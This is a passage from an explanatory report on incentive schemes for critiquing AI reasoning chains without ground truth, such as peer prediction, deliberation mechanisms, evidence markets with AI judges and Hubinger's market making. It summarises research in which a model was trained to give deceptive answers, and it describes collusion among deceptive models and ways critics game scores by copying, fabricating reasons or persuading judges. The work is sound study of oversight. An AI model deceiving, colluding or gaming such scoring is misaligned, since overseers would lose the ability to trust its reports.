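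Honest reporting isn't the only equilibrium. If one critic always reports "no flaw", the other earns zero whatever they do, so they have no reason to read either. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) proves a similar result for a market in which later reports determine earlier traders' pay. Everyone can still settle on the same empty report, but then no one after the first trader earns anything. The critics could also agree to swap the labels, flagging only chains they think are sound, and they would still earn 0.115. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) makes the same exception in its proof that honesty pays best, since its score cannot detect a consistent relabelling.

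The scores are small, so the money at stake has to be large. If a chain takes $74 worth of time to read, the buyer has to pay about $640 per point for an honest critic to break even. If the buyer uses one other chain for the subtraction, the critic gains $640, loses $640 or gets nothing on each chain. Averaging over many chains makes the pay steadier. Each chain also needs at least two readers, who together cost an average of $148, compared with $135 for one reader in the batch with seeded errors.

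### When critics copy the same chatbot

Now suppose two critics both paste in the same chatbot's verdicts, and the chatbot flags 22% of chains. They agree every time on the same chain and 65.7% of the time on different ones, so they score 0.343, about three times as much as honest critics. The corrected rule rewards any information that the critics share, wherever it came from. Critics could do the same without AI by flagging, for example, every chain that mentions a particular formula.

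A critic who is the only one copying the chatbot also does well. If the chatbot is as accurate as a careful critic and its mistakes are unrelated to those of an honest partner, pasting its verdict earns 0.115, as much as the partner earns for 40 minutes of reading.

In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) propose that the buyer also run the chatbot and compare each chain only with others on which it gave the same verdict. Within such a group, two copiers agree on every pair of chains, so they earn nothing after the subtraction. Two honest critics still earn something, because both pick up information that the chatbot's verdicts lack. The table shows what each pair earns when the buyer's chatbot gives the same verdicts as the copiers' chatbot and is as accurate as a careful critic.

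| Pair of critics | Agreement on the same chain | Score after the subtraction | Score after also allowing for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 77.2% | 0.115 | 0.077 |
| Both always report "no flaw" | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Both paste the chatbot's verdict | 100% | 0.343 | 0 |
| One honest, one pasting | 77.2% | 0.115 | 0 |

In the last row the honest critic earns nothing either, so this repair works only if most people in the pool do the work. The buyer also has to guess which chatbot the critics use. If both critics paste from a different chatbot that is equally accurate but makes unrelated mistakes, they still earn 0.305.

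Zhang and colleagues found the same weakness in real data. They had five language models do two tasks that people had already done: labeling social media comments for toxicity and choosing between pairs of AI answers. After controlling for one model's labels, another model's labels were often still clearly related to the human ones. When the buyer and the cheater used the same model, some relation remained, but it was weaker than that between two people's labels. This gap is enough to discourage critics who simply paste a chatbot's answer, but not those who do the work and then blend in the chatbot's view to match their colleagues better.

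The researchers then replaced some of the human labellers with simulated cheaters and checked how often a real worker outscored a cheater. On the pairs of AI answers, the real worker scored higher 85% of the time when the researchers allowed for the chatbot, compared with 70% under the ordinary subtraction. On toxicity, the rate rose only from 89% to 91%. Picking a label is much simpler than writing a critique, and people with money at stake may cheat more cleverly than the simulated cheaters did.

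### Comparing written critiques

Two pharmacists who find the same mistake will describe it in different words, so the buyer can't just count matches. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to measure how closely two reviews are related. Given the first critic's review, the model estimates the probability of the second critic's review, word by word. The first critic's score is the logarithm of this probability. A review that identifies a real problem makes it easier to predict what another careful reader will write.

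Suppose the model initially assigns a 2% chance to the remark "the calculation leaves out the factor for women". If it is first shown a critique that identifies the same error, the chance rises to 10%, a gain of ln(10/2) = 1.61. A vague review mentioning only that the chain estimates kidney function might raise it to 4%, a gain of 0.69. The vague reviewer earns that 0.69 for something anyone could have copied from the question.

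To prevent this, Lu and colleagues first give the model a synopsis of the item. In the example, a synopsis that mentions the kidney estimate would raise the starting chance to 4%. The vague review would then earn nothing for repeating the synopsis, while the real critique would still earn ln(10/4) = 0.92. The difference between the two reviewers' rewards does not change. The synopsis lowers the reward for machine-written text to the extent that such text mostly restates the item.

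The researchers tested both versions on 300 papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2020, before AI-written reviews were common. In 500 trials, they replaced a human review with one written by a language model and scored it against another human review of the same paper. Without a synopsis, the average score fell by 10.0 points for GPT-3.5's reviews and 2.9 for GPT-4's. With the paper's abstract as the synopsis, the drops were 9.2 and 5.4, and the scores varied less.

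Single scores were still very noisy. With the abstract, the difference between the human review's score and GPT-4's had a standard deviation of 14.7 points. Assuming a bell curve, which the differences roughly followed, GPT-4's review would outscore the human one in about 36% of comparisons. A buyer would need to average scores over many reviews before using them to set pay. The results also come from language models released in 2023, and the researchers assumed that the human reviews were better. They don't show how the method would score reviews by much stronger models, which may contain the same insights as a careful expert's.

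*Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests deliberate attempts to inflate the score, which Lu and colleagues had left for later work. It applies several tricks to peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions, such as adding empty filler sentences or rewriting every claim in its most extreme form. A language model's grades matched human ratings best, but these tricks could raise the grades. Scores based on shared information were much harder to inflate, and the most robust compared the texts statement by statement. A buyer who picks a scoring method because it agrees with human graders may therefore pick one that critics can easily game.

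### Peer prediction for language models

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses peer prediction to evaluate and train AI models whose answers nobody can check. In slides for ICLR 2026, Qiu and colleagues introduce the idea with a puzzle. A circle of radius 1 rolls around a circle of radius 3. How many times does it turn before it returns to its starting point? The obvious answer is three, but the correct answer is four. Someone who knows this can guess that most people will say three, but someone who believes the answer is three has no reason to expect anyone to say four.

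A layperson might rank the expertise of two people, Alice and Bob, by asking each to answer the question and predict the other's answer. If Alice predicts Bob correctly and Bob fails to predict Alice, the layperson ranks Alice higher. The ranking assumes that both are honest. If Alice earns a reward for predicting Bob and for being hard to predict, she can predict him honestly and answer at random herself.

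The repair is to ask only for answers and let a third party, Carol, make the predictions. Alice earns more if her answer helps Carol predict Bob's. In the paper, all three are language models. Carol's part falls to a model that the researchers call the expert, although it may be much weaker than the others; "predictor" is a clearer name here. For each pair of answers, the first model earns

log Pr(second answer | first answer) − log Pr(second answer),

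where the predictor supplies both probabilities. The method scores the full written reasoning, typically 300 to 1,000 words, as well as the final answer.

For the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first taught an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the predictor had only 135 million parameters and nobody supplied correct answers. Having a 7-billion-parameter model grade the answers directly worked less well.

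They also measured how well the scores distinguished honest from deceptive answers. Direct grading did worse than guessing when the deceptive model was five to 20 times the size of the grader. Peer prediction became more reliable as the size gap widened, and still worked when the gap was more than a hundredfold. The researchers attribute this to a weak predictor relying more on what it has just read, because it can't work out the answer itself. A helpful answer then improves its predictions a lot, and a misleading one does more damage.

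The pattern has exceptions. When a 360-million-parameter predictor compared honest and deceptive versions of a 3-billion-parameter model, the honest version scored higher on 80% of questions. With a 3-billion-parameter predictor and a 7-billion-parameter model, the figure was only 44%. Strong predictors were also poor at identifying correct answers. With a 7-billion-parameter predictor, answers with higher scores were slightly more likely to be wrong, whereas direct grading by a model of the same size gave the best results in the comparison.

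How well the method works also depends on the subject. Across topics within mathematics, biology and physics, the correlation between average score and accuracy was between 0.75 and 0.82. In the humanities it was close to zero, and in general knowledge it was −0.56. A buyer might therefore use the method for a dose calculation but shouldn't assume it works for a disputed point of law. Qiu and colleagues suggest testing possible predictors on a few questions with known answers, so in practice the buyer still needs some ground truth.

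### What honesty depends on

Critics need independent information. Two pharmacists who learned the same outdated rule will confirm each other's mistake and be paid for it. But if Alice knows something and is sure that neither Bob nor Carol knows anything related, reporting it can't raise her score. Qiu and colleagues suggest using a large and varied group so that she can never be sure, but they call this a heuristic. A large group would also be expensive for a buyer who needs specialists to read 40-minute chains. In their formal proof, Qiu and colleagues assume that everyone starts with the same expectations about how answers are related, or that the group is large enough for the differences to average out.

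Critics must also have no outside interest in the verdict. Lehmann's review assumes that people care about their pay and not about what the buyer does with their answers. He notes that a policy adviser with political views breaks this assumption, and that such cases need different mechanisms. In the worked example, a critic who finds a flaw and hides it gives up 0.52 points, or about $335 at $640 per point. A critic who would gain more than that from the model's approval, perhaps because they own shares in the developer, will do better by hiding the flaw. The buyer can raise the dollar value of each point, but usually won't know how much a critic would gain from approval.

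Finally, the critics must not collude. In a test with four models by Qiu and colleagues, a predictor with 7 billion parameters scored honest models higher when only one model was deceptive, but scored deceptive models higher when two or three were. A much smaller predictor still favoured honesty with two deceivers, and gave mixed results with three. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) looks for payments that make honesty the best-paid equilibrium, which gives critics who discuss strategy in advance a reason to choose it but doesn't guarantee that they will.

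### Whether people settle on empty answers

Gao, Mao and colleagues ran the first controlled online experiment on this question in *Trick or Treat* (2014). Players on Mechanical Turk imagined collecting sweets at a house that gave out M&M's and gummy bears in unknown proportions. Each player secretly received one sweet and then told a clown which kind it was. The clown paid each player according to their own claim and the others' claims. Groups of three or four played 20 or 30 rounds. They could see earlier claims but couldn't talk to each other.

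In the first version, honest play earned an average of $0.91 per round, while each player earned $1.50 if everyone claimed M&M's. The share of groups in which everyone claimed M&M's rose from 8% to about 46%, and only about 5% of groups ended up honest. When the researchers then paid the same whether everyone claimed M&M's or everyone claimed gummy bears, 36% of groups settled on gummy bears, the more common sweet.

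In another version, honest play paid $0.50 and claiming the same sweet paid only $0.15. Fewer than 2% of groups settled on an empty agreement, but none settled on honesty. So making empty agreement unprofitable, as the subtraction does, may not be enough to produce honest reports. Two thirds of the players who played alone for a flat $0.90 per round were honest throughout.

Lehmann points out that this comparison favours flat pay, because the players already knew the truth and had no work to do. Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025), in *Peer betting to elicit unverifiable information*, tested a case where getting information takes effort. Their rule is simple enough to explain to participants. In the worked example, a critic who flags a chain earns the share of critics who flagged it minus the expected 22%, and a critic who reports "no flaw" earns 22% minus that share. If everyone is honest,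 flagging a flawed chain gains 48 points and flagging a sound one loses 12. If everyone gives the same report, the buyer cancels all payments.

The researchers recruited 210 American students to guess which of two boxes of coloured balls a computer had chosen. Before guessing, the students could count the zeros in a grid to earn a look at one ball from the chosen box. Paying for correct guesses raised the share who did the counting by 23 percentage points compared with flat pay. Peer betting raised it by 14 to 16 points, although the margin of error was wide. In a second study, peer betting led more people to admit breaking Covid-19 rules.

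Paid critique has features of both experiments. Reading a chain takes effort, as counting zeros did, so flat pay would probably perform worse than it did with the sweets. But specialists in a small pool may review many of the same chains and learn each other's habits, as the players on Mechanical Turk did. Assigning critics at random and hiding their colleagues' reports would make it harder for them to converge on the same uninformative answer.

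Much of the other evidence doesn't test the payment rules. In many studies, researchers told participants that honesty would maximize their pay but didn't explain how. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and finds that it reliably makes answers more accurate. But honesty maximizes pay only if everyone else is honest too, and he warns that people may stop trusting the researchers' claim once they learn this. Experts who work for the same buyer for months would have time to learn it.

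## Theory: paying critics for improving a judge's forecast

Comparing critics' reports requires at least two readers per chain of reasoning, and it rewards whatever those readers happen to share. A buyer who expects to learn later whether the chain was sound, perhaps from a specialist panel's review next month, can instead pay a single critic for improving a judge's forecast. The judge forecasts whether the chain is sound before and after reading the critique, and the buyer pays the critic according to how much the forecast improved.

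### Paying for a better forecast

Suppose the judge thinks the enoxaparin chain is 80% likely to be sound. A pharmacist points out the missing factor of 0.85, and the judge lowers the figure to 30%. A market scoring rule turns this change into a payment. The best-known version, the logarithmic rule that the economist Robin Hanson proposed for prediction markets, pays

ln(new probability of the true outcome ÷ old probability of the true outcome).

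If the panel finds the chain flawed, the pharmacist earns ln(0.7/0.2) = 1.25 units for raising the judge's probability of that outcome from 20% to 70%. If the panel finds the chain sound, the pharmacist loses 0.98 units for lowering the judge's probability of that outcome from 80% to 30%. The buyer sets the dollar value of a unit in advance.

Exaggerating lowers a critic's expected pay. A pharmacist who is 70% sure of the flaw expects to gain 0.58 units by saying so, if the judge accepts that estimate. Claiming to be 95% sure would raise the gain to 1.56 units if the chain is flawed but raise the loss to 2.77 units if it is sound, so the expected gain would drop to 0.26 units.

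A critic who correctly reports "no error found" is also paid. If the critique raises the judge's probability that the chain is sound from 80% to 90%, the critic gains 0.12 units if the chain is sound and loses 0.69 if it is flawed. A critic who only repeats the previous critique earns nothing, because the judge's forecast doesn't change.

Adding critics does not raise the buyer's maximum payment. Each critic starts from the previous critic's forecast, so the payments add up to the score for the total change. If the judge starts out 80% confident that the chain is sound and it is flawed, all the critics together can earn at most ln(1/0.2) = 1.61 units.

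### The deliberation mechanism

Srinivasan and colleagues use this rule to pay for explanations as well as forecasts. Their deliberation mechanism has four steps:

1. Critics arrive one at a time. Each sees everything that earlier critics wrote and every forecast the judge has recorded.
2. The critic tells the judge how likely the chain is to be sound, and may also take the trouble to explain why.
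3. The judge records a new forecast.
4. When the truth comes out, the buyer pays each critic for the change in the judge's forecast that followed their report. The buyer also pays the judge for the accuracy of every forecast along the way, which makes it best for the judge to record honest ones.

Explanations help the judge see how much critics' reports overlap, since critics often know the same things. Suppose three pharmacists each say that the chain of reasoning is probably flawed. If each found a different mistake, the judge should be almost certain that it is flawed. If all three noticed the same missing factor, the second and third reports add much less. The judge can't tell which is the case if the pharmacists give only probabilities.

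To measure the gain, Srinivasan and colleagues assume that any two critics share a fraction ρ of their information. One unit of evidence is the amount that a single critic has, measured by how far it moves the log odds (the logarithm of the odds) on average. If t critics report only probabilities, the judge has to discount all of them for possible overlap and ends up with

t / (1 + (t − 1)ρ)

units. With explanations, the judge can count each piece of information once. The first critic then contributes 1 unit, the second 1 − ρ, and the third (1 − ρ)^(1 + α), where a larger α means that later critics run out of new things to say sooner.

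With three critics and an overlap of 0.5, bare probabilities yield 3/2 = 1.5 units. If α is also 0.5, explanations yield 1 + 0.5 + 0.35 = 1.85. If one unit moves the log odds by 1, a judge who starts at 50:50 would reach about 82% confidence with bare probabilities and 86% with explanations. Matching three critics who give explanations would take 13 who don't. In this example, bare probabilities cannot provide more than 2 units however many critics are added, while explanations approach 2.71.

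These gains depend on partial overlap between critics. If critics share nothing or everything, explanations add no information. If α is 1, explanations let the judge learn faster but eventually lead to the same 2 units.

The model leaves out another use of explanations, letting the judge check the critique. It assumes that an honest critic has already combined everything known so far, so the judge adopts the critic's probability. The judge never looks up the Cockcroft-Gault formula or redoes the multiplication, though the evidence field in a structured critique was meant to allow these checks. The model may therefore understate the value of a good explanation, and it cannot represent a judge who is misled by a bad one.

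### Why critics would leave out their reasons

If the judge adopts the critic's probability with or without an explanation, the critic gains nothing by writing one. An explanation would help later critics and the judge, but the critic would have to put in the effort of writing it. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that critics in this situation will send only their probabilities, without explanations.

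Their solution is for the judge to commit in advance to ignoring any report without reasons, so that such a report leaves the forecast unchanged and earns the critic nothing. The judge will be tempted to break this commitment, because a judge paid for accuracy would do better to believe a trusted pharmacist who says "90% likely to be flawed". If the judge is an AI, the buyer could remove the temptation by not showing it numbers that come without reasons.

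The payment must also cover the critic's effort. The value of a unit has to exceed

cost of the explanation ÷ expected improvement in the judge's score,

and the buyer has to set it before the critic starts.

The critics from the previous section provide an example. They flag 70% of flawed chains and 10% of sound ones, and a fifth of all chains are flawed. A report from one of them improves the judge's score by 0.145 units on average. If the explanation takes five minutes and costs $9.25, a unit must be worth at least $64. But this assumes, as the model does, that the critic already has the information. If the critic must first spend $74 worth of time reading the chain, the figure rises to $575. Payments would then look like this:

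| Critic's report | Truth | Share of chains | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw found | Flawed | 14% | $666 |
| Flaw found | Sound | 8% | −$454 |
| No flaw found | Sound | 72% | $82 |
| No flaw found | Flawed | 6% | −$550 |

The critic earns $83 on average, just enough to cover their time. A second critic whose mistakes are unrelated to the first one's would add only 0.095 units, so the buyer would have to offer about $880 per unit. If only 5% of chains were flawed, even the first critic would need about $1,770 per unit.

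A careful critic would lose hundreds of dollars on one chain in seven. Few pharmacists would accept such terms, and the buyer might struggle to collect what they owed. A fixed fee would offset some of the losses without encouraging exaggeration, but it would also go to critics who read nothing.

Large swings in pay can also distort the reports. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) notes that a scoring rule that rewards honesty in people who care only about average pay may not do so in people who dislike risk. For example, a critic might be risk-averse enough to only just turn down a coin flip between winning $1,000 and losing $500. In a standard model of risk aversion, if this critic is 70% sure of a flaw and the judge's initial forecast is 20%, the critic does best to report 51%. The buyer can correct for this by fitting the formula that converts scores into dollars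 to the critic's attitude to risk, but would have to know that attitude.

### Honest forecasts with the wrong reasons

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that it is an equilibrium for everyone to report honestly, but the result is weaker for the reasons critics give than for the probabilities they report. A critic expects to lose money by misstating a probability, but loses nothing by giving a false reason that supports an honest probability.

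Suppose a pharmacist doubts the enoxaparin chain because a chatbot flagged it. The pharmacist could report an honest 70% but invent a plausible worry about the patient's weight. The judge's forecast and the pharmacist's pay would be the same as if the pharmacist had given the real reason. This is a serious problem for a buyer who wants to train a model on the critiques, because the buyer is paying for the explanation.

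The proposed remedy is to also give each critic a share of the judge's later scores. A false explanation would make those scores worse, because later critics can separate old information from new only if earlier explanations are true. But each critic's income would then depend partly on what later critics do and whether there are any.

Critics may also care about what the buyer does with the forecast. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) studies people who are scored on a report that can also trigger an approval they want. Suppose a hospital approves any chain with a forecast of at least 80%, and a critic who owns shares in the developer thinks the chain is 70% likely to be sound. Claiming 80% lowers the critic's expected payment by 0.028 units, or about $16 at $575 per unit. A critic who would gain more than that from approval will exaggerate.

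Lovén and Tarkoma show that the buyer can still approve the right cases by raising the approval threshold. If approval is worth $100 to the critic, the hospital should require a forecast of about 96%. A critic who believes 80% would lose about $100 by claiming 96%, so less confident critics will not try. Those between 80% and 96% will exaggerate to reach the threshold, so the hospital approves the right chains but can no longer treat the forecasts as critics' true beliefs. The hospital also has to know how much approval is worth to each critic.

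### When the truth never arrives

For the many questions that no panel will settle, Srinivasan and colleagues suggest treating the judge's final forecast as the truth. They borrow the idea from *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, which describes a form of peer prediction in which traders report one after another.

In that market, a random draw after each report decides whether trading ends. The last few traders receive a flat fee, and everyone else's pay is their score against the final forecast. If the pharmacist moves the probability of a flaw from 20% to 70% and the final forecast is 90%, the pharmacist earns 0.9 × 1.25 − 0.1 × 0.98 = 1.03 units.

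This creates an incentive to make the last trader more certain. From a 50:50 start, the first of two traders earns only 0.02 units if they agree on 60%, but 0.49 if they agree on 95%. A trader may therefore gain by overstating a finding if the last trader will believe it. The flat fees exist to prevent this by ensuring that several informed people report after any trader whom the market scores, so that their knowledge outweighs the exaggeration.

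The number of people needed depends on how much each one knows. For critics as accurate as those in the earlier example, the paper's formula guarantees honesty if at least 15 more critics follow, though fewer might be enough in practice. A market designed to score ten critics on average, with a flat fee for the last 15, would involve about 25 people, and their reading time alone would cost $1,850 per chain. Each critic would also have a 46% chance of getting the flat fee, however carefully they read.

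The proof also requires critics' information to be independent given the truth. The deliberation mechanism is meant for critics whose information overlaps, so the proof does not apply to it. Srinivasan and colleagues describe the combined version without proving that it works. They argue that a misleading explanation is unlikely to survive because later critics can correct it.

Lehmann is more sceptical. He considers "market" a misnomer for a sequence of peer comparisons, and sees little reason to trust an ordinary prediction market that settles on its own final price, because he regards it as a bubble whose prices are tied to no real outcome. One group of researchers ran a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, and paid traders based on the final prices because the replications took so long. The market correctly predicted 75% of the outcomes, but Lehmann doesn't count this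 in favour of the method, because the traders had expected the real results to decide their pay.

### Paying for persuasion

When critics are scored against the judge's final opinion instead of the truth, the buyer is paying them to persuade the judge. Suppose the woman's creatinine had been 1.0 mg/dL, so that leaving out the factor of 0.85 did not affect the dose. A critic presents the omission as a dangerous error, and the judge lowers the probability that the recommended dose is right from 80% to 30%. If a panel later confirms the dose, the critic loses 0.98 units. If no panel meets and the forecast stays at 30%, the critic gains 0.58 units.

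Later critics may well correct an arithmetic error that anyone can check, but they are less likely to correct a confident, wrong claim about professional practice, especially if only a few specialists would recognize the error and none of them is in the pool. The self-resolving version is therefore weakest on questions where the buyer most needs a substitute for ground truth.

Srinivasan and colleagues see language models as natural judges because a model can read long explanations, keep a running summary for the next critic and work without a reward for accuracy. Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) give a reason for caution in *Predictive Credit*. They asked an AI model to predict how a planned change would affect a machine-learning experiment, first from a description alone and then with a structured explanation of why the change should work. The same model had written the explanation beforehand.

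On 72 cases that used chemical toxicity data, the explanations reduced the difference between two forecasts of the same case by 64.5% but hardly improved their accuracy. Explanations written for a different run of the same experiment had almost the same effect. When Ning and colleagues gave the same explanations to another model, its forecasts again became more consistent, but its average error rose from 0.018 to 0.020. The forecaster could use good information, because in a separate test an explanation of a known mechanism, written by the researchers, did reduce its error.

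These were predictions about experiments, not verdicts on reasoning chains. But if an AI judge reacts to critiques in the same way, its forecast could stabilize without becoming more accurate, and a self-resolving scheme would pay critics as if the forecast had improved.

Srinivasan and colleagues also propose a deliberation tree for cases with more critiques than one judge can read. Each small group of critics reports to a local judge, who passes a single forecast and a combined explanation to a judge at the next level. Judges at every level ignore forecasts that come without reasons. This limits how much anyone has to read, but a pharmacist's remark about bleeding risk would not reach the top judge if a local judge left it out of the explanation. Srinivasan and colleagues list testing the deliberation mechanism with human experts as a next step, and nobody has yet reported such a test.

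### Evidence markets

*Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) proposes a market in which people can submit evidence, bet on the outcome, or do both. This would suit an expert who knows something useful but does not want to gamble. Gensyn's plain-language account, *Markets That Explain Themselves*, gives the example of a litigator who has never placed a bet. She submits a contract clause that one AI model misreads and another gets right, and the market pays her even though she has no stake in which model wins.

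The design changes one part of the logarithmic rule, its liquidity. This number, β, determines how much money an improvement in the forecast earns and how much a trader must spend to move the price. In an ordinary market it stays fixed. In an evidence market it falls as good evidence accumulates, and a trader earns

β after × ln(new probability of the true outcome) − β before × ln(old probability of the true outcome).

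The logarithm of a probability is negative, so a smaller β shrinks the deduction in the first term. A trader who leaves the forecast alone but supplies evidence that lowers β therefore always profits. Hossain and colleagues show that expected pay splits into two parts. Belief pay rewards the improvement in the forecast, as in an ordinary market. Evidence pay equals the fall in β multiplied by the entropy of the forecast, a measure of uncertainty that is 0.69 at 50:50 and 0.20 at 95:5.

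Suppose a critique lowers β from 100 to 80, and amounts are in dollars. When the market's odds are 50:50, the evidence alone earns an expected 20 × 0.69 = $13.90. At 95:5 it earns an expected $4.00, if the market's odds are right. Gensyn presents this as a strength, because the market pays most for evidence when its forecast is most uncertain. But a critic who finds a fatal error in a chain of reasoning that everyone trusts gives the buyer something very valuable, and in that case the market's odds are badly wrong.

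That critic's earnings depend on how the buyer runs the market. Traders can report probabilities directly and receive a score later, or they can buy and sell shares from an automated market maker, a program that quotes prices. The two forms pay the same to someone who bets up to their true belief, but not to someone who submits only evidence. The table shows the payments when the market probability that the chain is sound is 95% and the critic is 90% sure it is flawed.

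| What the critic does | Pay if flawed | Pay if sound | Critic's expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence only, direct reports | $59.90 | $1.00 | $54.00 |
| Evidence only, market maker | $3.10 | $3.10 | $3.10 |
| Bet only | $289.00 | −$225.10 | $237.60 |
| Evidence and bet | $291.10 | −$179.10 | $244.10 |

With direct reports, the critic can earn a fair amount without betting. The market maker, which Hossain and colleagues consider more practical because traders pay up front, gives only a fixed rebate of $3.10. To earn much against a confident market, the critic must also buy about 470 shares that pay $1 each if the chain is flawed, putting $179 at risk. The design was supposed to make this gamble unnecessary. For someone who would have bet anyway, the evidence adds only $6.50 to expected pay, although it reduces the possible loss.

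When β falls and nobody trades, the market maker also has the odd effect of moving the price further toward whichever outcome was already more likely. Here the probability of a sound chain would rise from 95% to 97.5%, even though the new evidence shows a flaw. The price is corrected only when someone who has read the evidence trades on it. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that evidence alone moves the price in this version but not in the other.

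A larger omission is effort, since Hossain and colleagues assume that traders already have their evidence and leave the cost of acquiring it to later work. A pharmacist whose time reading the chain and writing the critique is worth $83 would not do it for $13.90. For evidence pay alone to cover the $83, a critique would have to lower β by about 120 at odds of 50:50, or about 420 at 95:5. The buyer can start with a higher β, but that raises the market's maximum loss, which is β × ln 2 for a yes-or-no question that starts at 50:50.

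### Letting the evidence decide

An evidence market can pay out based on an outside result, such as a panel's verdict, or on the evidence itself. In the second case, the market closes after a set number of submissions, K, and calculates what share of them supports each answer. It then draws the winning answer at random, with better-supported answers more likely to be drawn. A temperature setting controls how much more likely.

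This rule fits Hossain and colleagues' main example, which is judging whether one AI model is better than another at some task. Each submission is a test question, and it supports the models that answer it correctly. Hossain and colleagues suggest scoring a test question by the number of models that get it wrong divided by the number that get it right. With four models, a test question scores 3 if one gets it right, 1 if two do, and 0 if all or none do.

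The market is poorly suited to judging a single reasoning chain. Suppose ten people submit evidence on the enoxaparin chain. Nine each confirm that one step is correct, and the tenth shows that step six leaves out the factor for women. One valid objection should be enough to reject the chain, but 90% of the evidence supports the chain. At a temperature of 0.1, the market would produce a verdict of "sound" more than 99.9% of the time, and at a temperature of 1 it would do so 69% of the time. Under the suggested scoring formula, each confirmation would also earn as much credit as finding the error.

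A buyer could avoid this by asking a comparative question, such as which of two models makes fewer dosing errors, and treating each checked chain as one piece of evidence. Gensyn accepts that the gap between evidence and verdict is wider outside model comparisons, and that the design does not suit questions that people can't break into separate, checkable pieces.

The random draw is meant to discourage people from hiding evidence. If the market picked the answer with the most support, someone with a large bet and damaging evidence would have good reason to keep quiet. Hossain and colleagues prove a limit on how far withholding evidence can shift a trader's forecast of the draw. For a trader who holds one of the ten submissions, the limit is five percentage points at a temperature of 1 but 50 points at 0.1. A high temperature therefore discourages withholding but makes the payout more random.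 They reply that the draw only determines who gets paid, so the buyer can ignore it and read the answer from the evidence.

### An AI judge and staked disputes

Paying for evidence gives people a reason to fabricate it, and when the evidence also decides the outcome, a convincing fake can change the result. Other traders are poor referees because anyone who has bet that the chain is sound will want to reject evidence of a flaw. Anyone who plans to trade later also gains by rejecting all evidence, since accepted evidence uses up the money left for them to earn. Hossain and colleagues therefore reject peer prediction as a way of checking submissions and use a language model instead.

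The AI judge reads each submission together with the earlier evidence, accepts or rejects it and explains why. Anyone who disagrees then has a limited time to challenge the decision by putting up a stake. If several people want to challenge, an auction gives the right to the one who offers the largest stake. The winner writes a counter-argument, and the judge decides again based on the whole record. If it reverses its decision, the challenger gets the stake back with a small reward; otherwise the challenger loses it. Trading continues in the meantime. The market charges each trader the highest price that the pending evidence could justify and later refunds the difference.

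The size of the stake determines which mistakes people will challenge. With a $100 stake and a $20 reward, a challenge is worthwhile only if the challenger thinks the judge is at least 83% likely to change its decision. A lower stake would bring more challenges, including frivolous ones. Traders with large bets on the outcome have an extra reason to challenge, whether or not the judge was right. Hossain and colleagues recommend upper and lower limits on stakes, partly to stop wealthy traders from dominating disputes.

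As with a bounty, the challenger's pay depends on the judge's decision rather than on the truth. If the model wrongly treats the Cockcroft-Gault formula as having no factor for women, a pharmacist can cite the drug's label and probably win. But if the disagreement is about whether a frail patient should receive the drug at all, there may be no document to cite, and the appeal goes back to the judge that made the first decision.

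The judge can also reward persuasion when an outside result settles the market. In that case, Hossain and colleagues suggest measuring the quality of evidence by how far it moves the AI judge's forecast in either direction. Someone who submits a false but convincing objection without betting would then be paid for it, whatever the panel later decides. Under the deliberation mechanism, the same person would lose money once the panel found the chain sound. Hossain and colleagues expect that false or repeated claims won't change a competent judge's forecast. They note that their model neither rewards nor penalizes bad evidence, and suggest that a market could require a stake with each submission.

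Gensyn acknowledges that the AI judge is a single point of failure and that traders with money at stake will probe it harder than any benchmark does. It still considers the approach worth pursuing because checking evidence is easier than producing it, models are getting better at checking it, and better dispute rules could catch some of the remaining errors. It rejects a simpler flat bounty for good examples because a bounty pays as much for a trivial example as for a decisive one and does not settle the original question.

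Gensyn also has a commercial interest in the answer. *Evidence Markets* has four authors, two of whom work at Gensyn, and in April 2026 the company launched Delphi, a platform for markets that AI settles. According to The Block's *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform* (2026), anyone who creates a market on Delphi earns 1.5% of its trading volume once it settles. That fee rewards people for creating markets that attract a lot of betting, but a hospital that wants one dose calculation checked would have to put up the money itself.

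## Theory and simulation: markets in which AI systems supply the critiques

A hospital has to pay a pharmacist for about 40 minutes of reading to check one chain of reasoning, and several of the schemes above need more than one reader. Some designers therefore let AI systems compete to supply the critiques and use human experts only to decide which ones to believe or buy. If a pharmacist can weigh the competing arguments about a chain in five minutes instead of 40, the pharmacist's time for 1,000 chains costs $9,250 instead of $74,000.

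AI critics are also easier to give incentives to. The incentive is usually a reward, a number that a training program uses to make a model produce more of whatever scored well. A developer can give a model a large negative reward for a bad critique, whereas few pharmacists would agree to pay $550 for writing one.

### Hubinger's market making

In *AI safety via market making* (2020), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger describes a training procedure with two AI models and a person. One model, called the predictor here, forecasts what the person will eventually believe. The other, the persuader, writes arguments. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether the enoxaparin dose is right, the procedure runs as follows:

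1. The predictor estimates how likely the person will think a "yes" is after hearing all the arguments.
2. The persuader writes the argument that it expects to move this estimate furthest, in either direction.
3. The predictor reads the argument and gives a new estimate.
4. The two models repeat steps two and three until the estimate stops changing.
5. The person considers the arguments and gives a final probability.
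6. The predictor loses points for every estimate that differed from the person's final probability. The persuader earns points for each argument according to how far it moved the estimate.

Suppose the predictor first estimates that the pharmacist will end up 80% confident in the dose. The persuader points out the missing factor for women, and the estimate falls to 10%, which earns the persuader 0.7 points. The persuader then claims that the patient's weight is wrong. The predictor predicts that the pharmacist will dismiss this, so the estimate stays at 10% and the persuader earns nothing. After training, the developer discards the persuader and keeps the predictor, which should now directly predict the opinion a pharmacist would reach after hearing every relevant argument.

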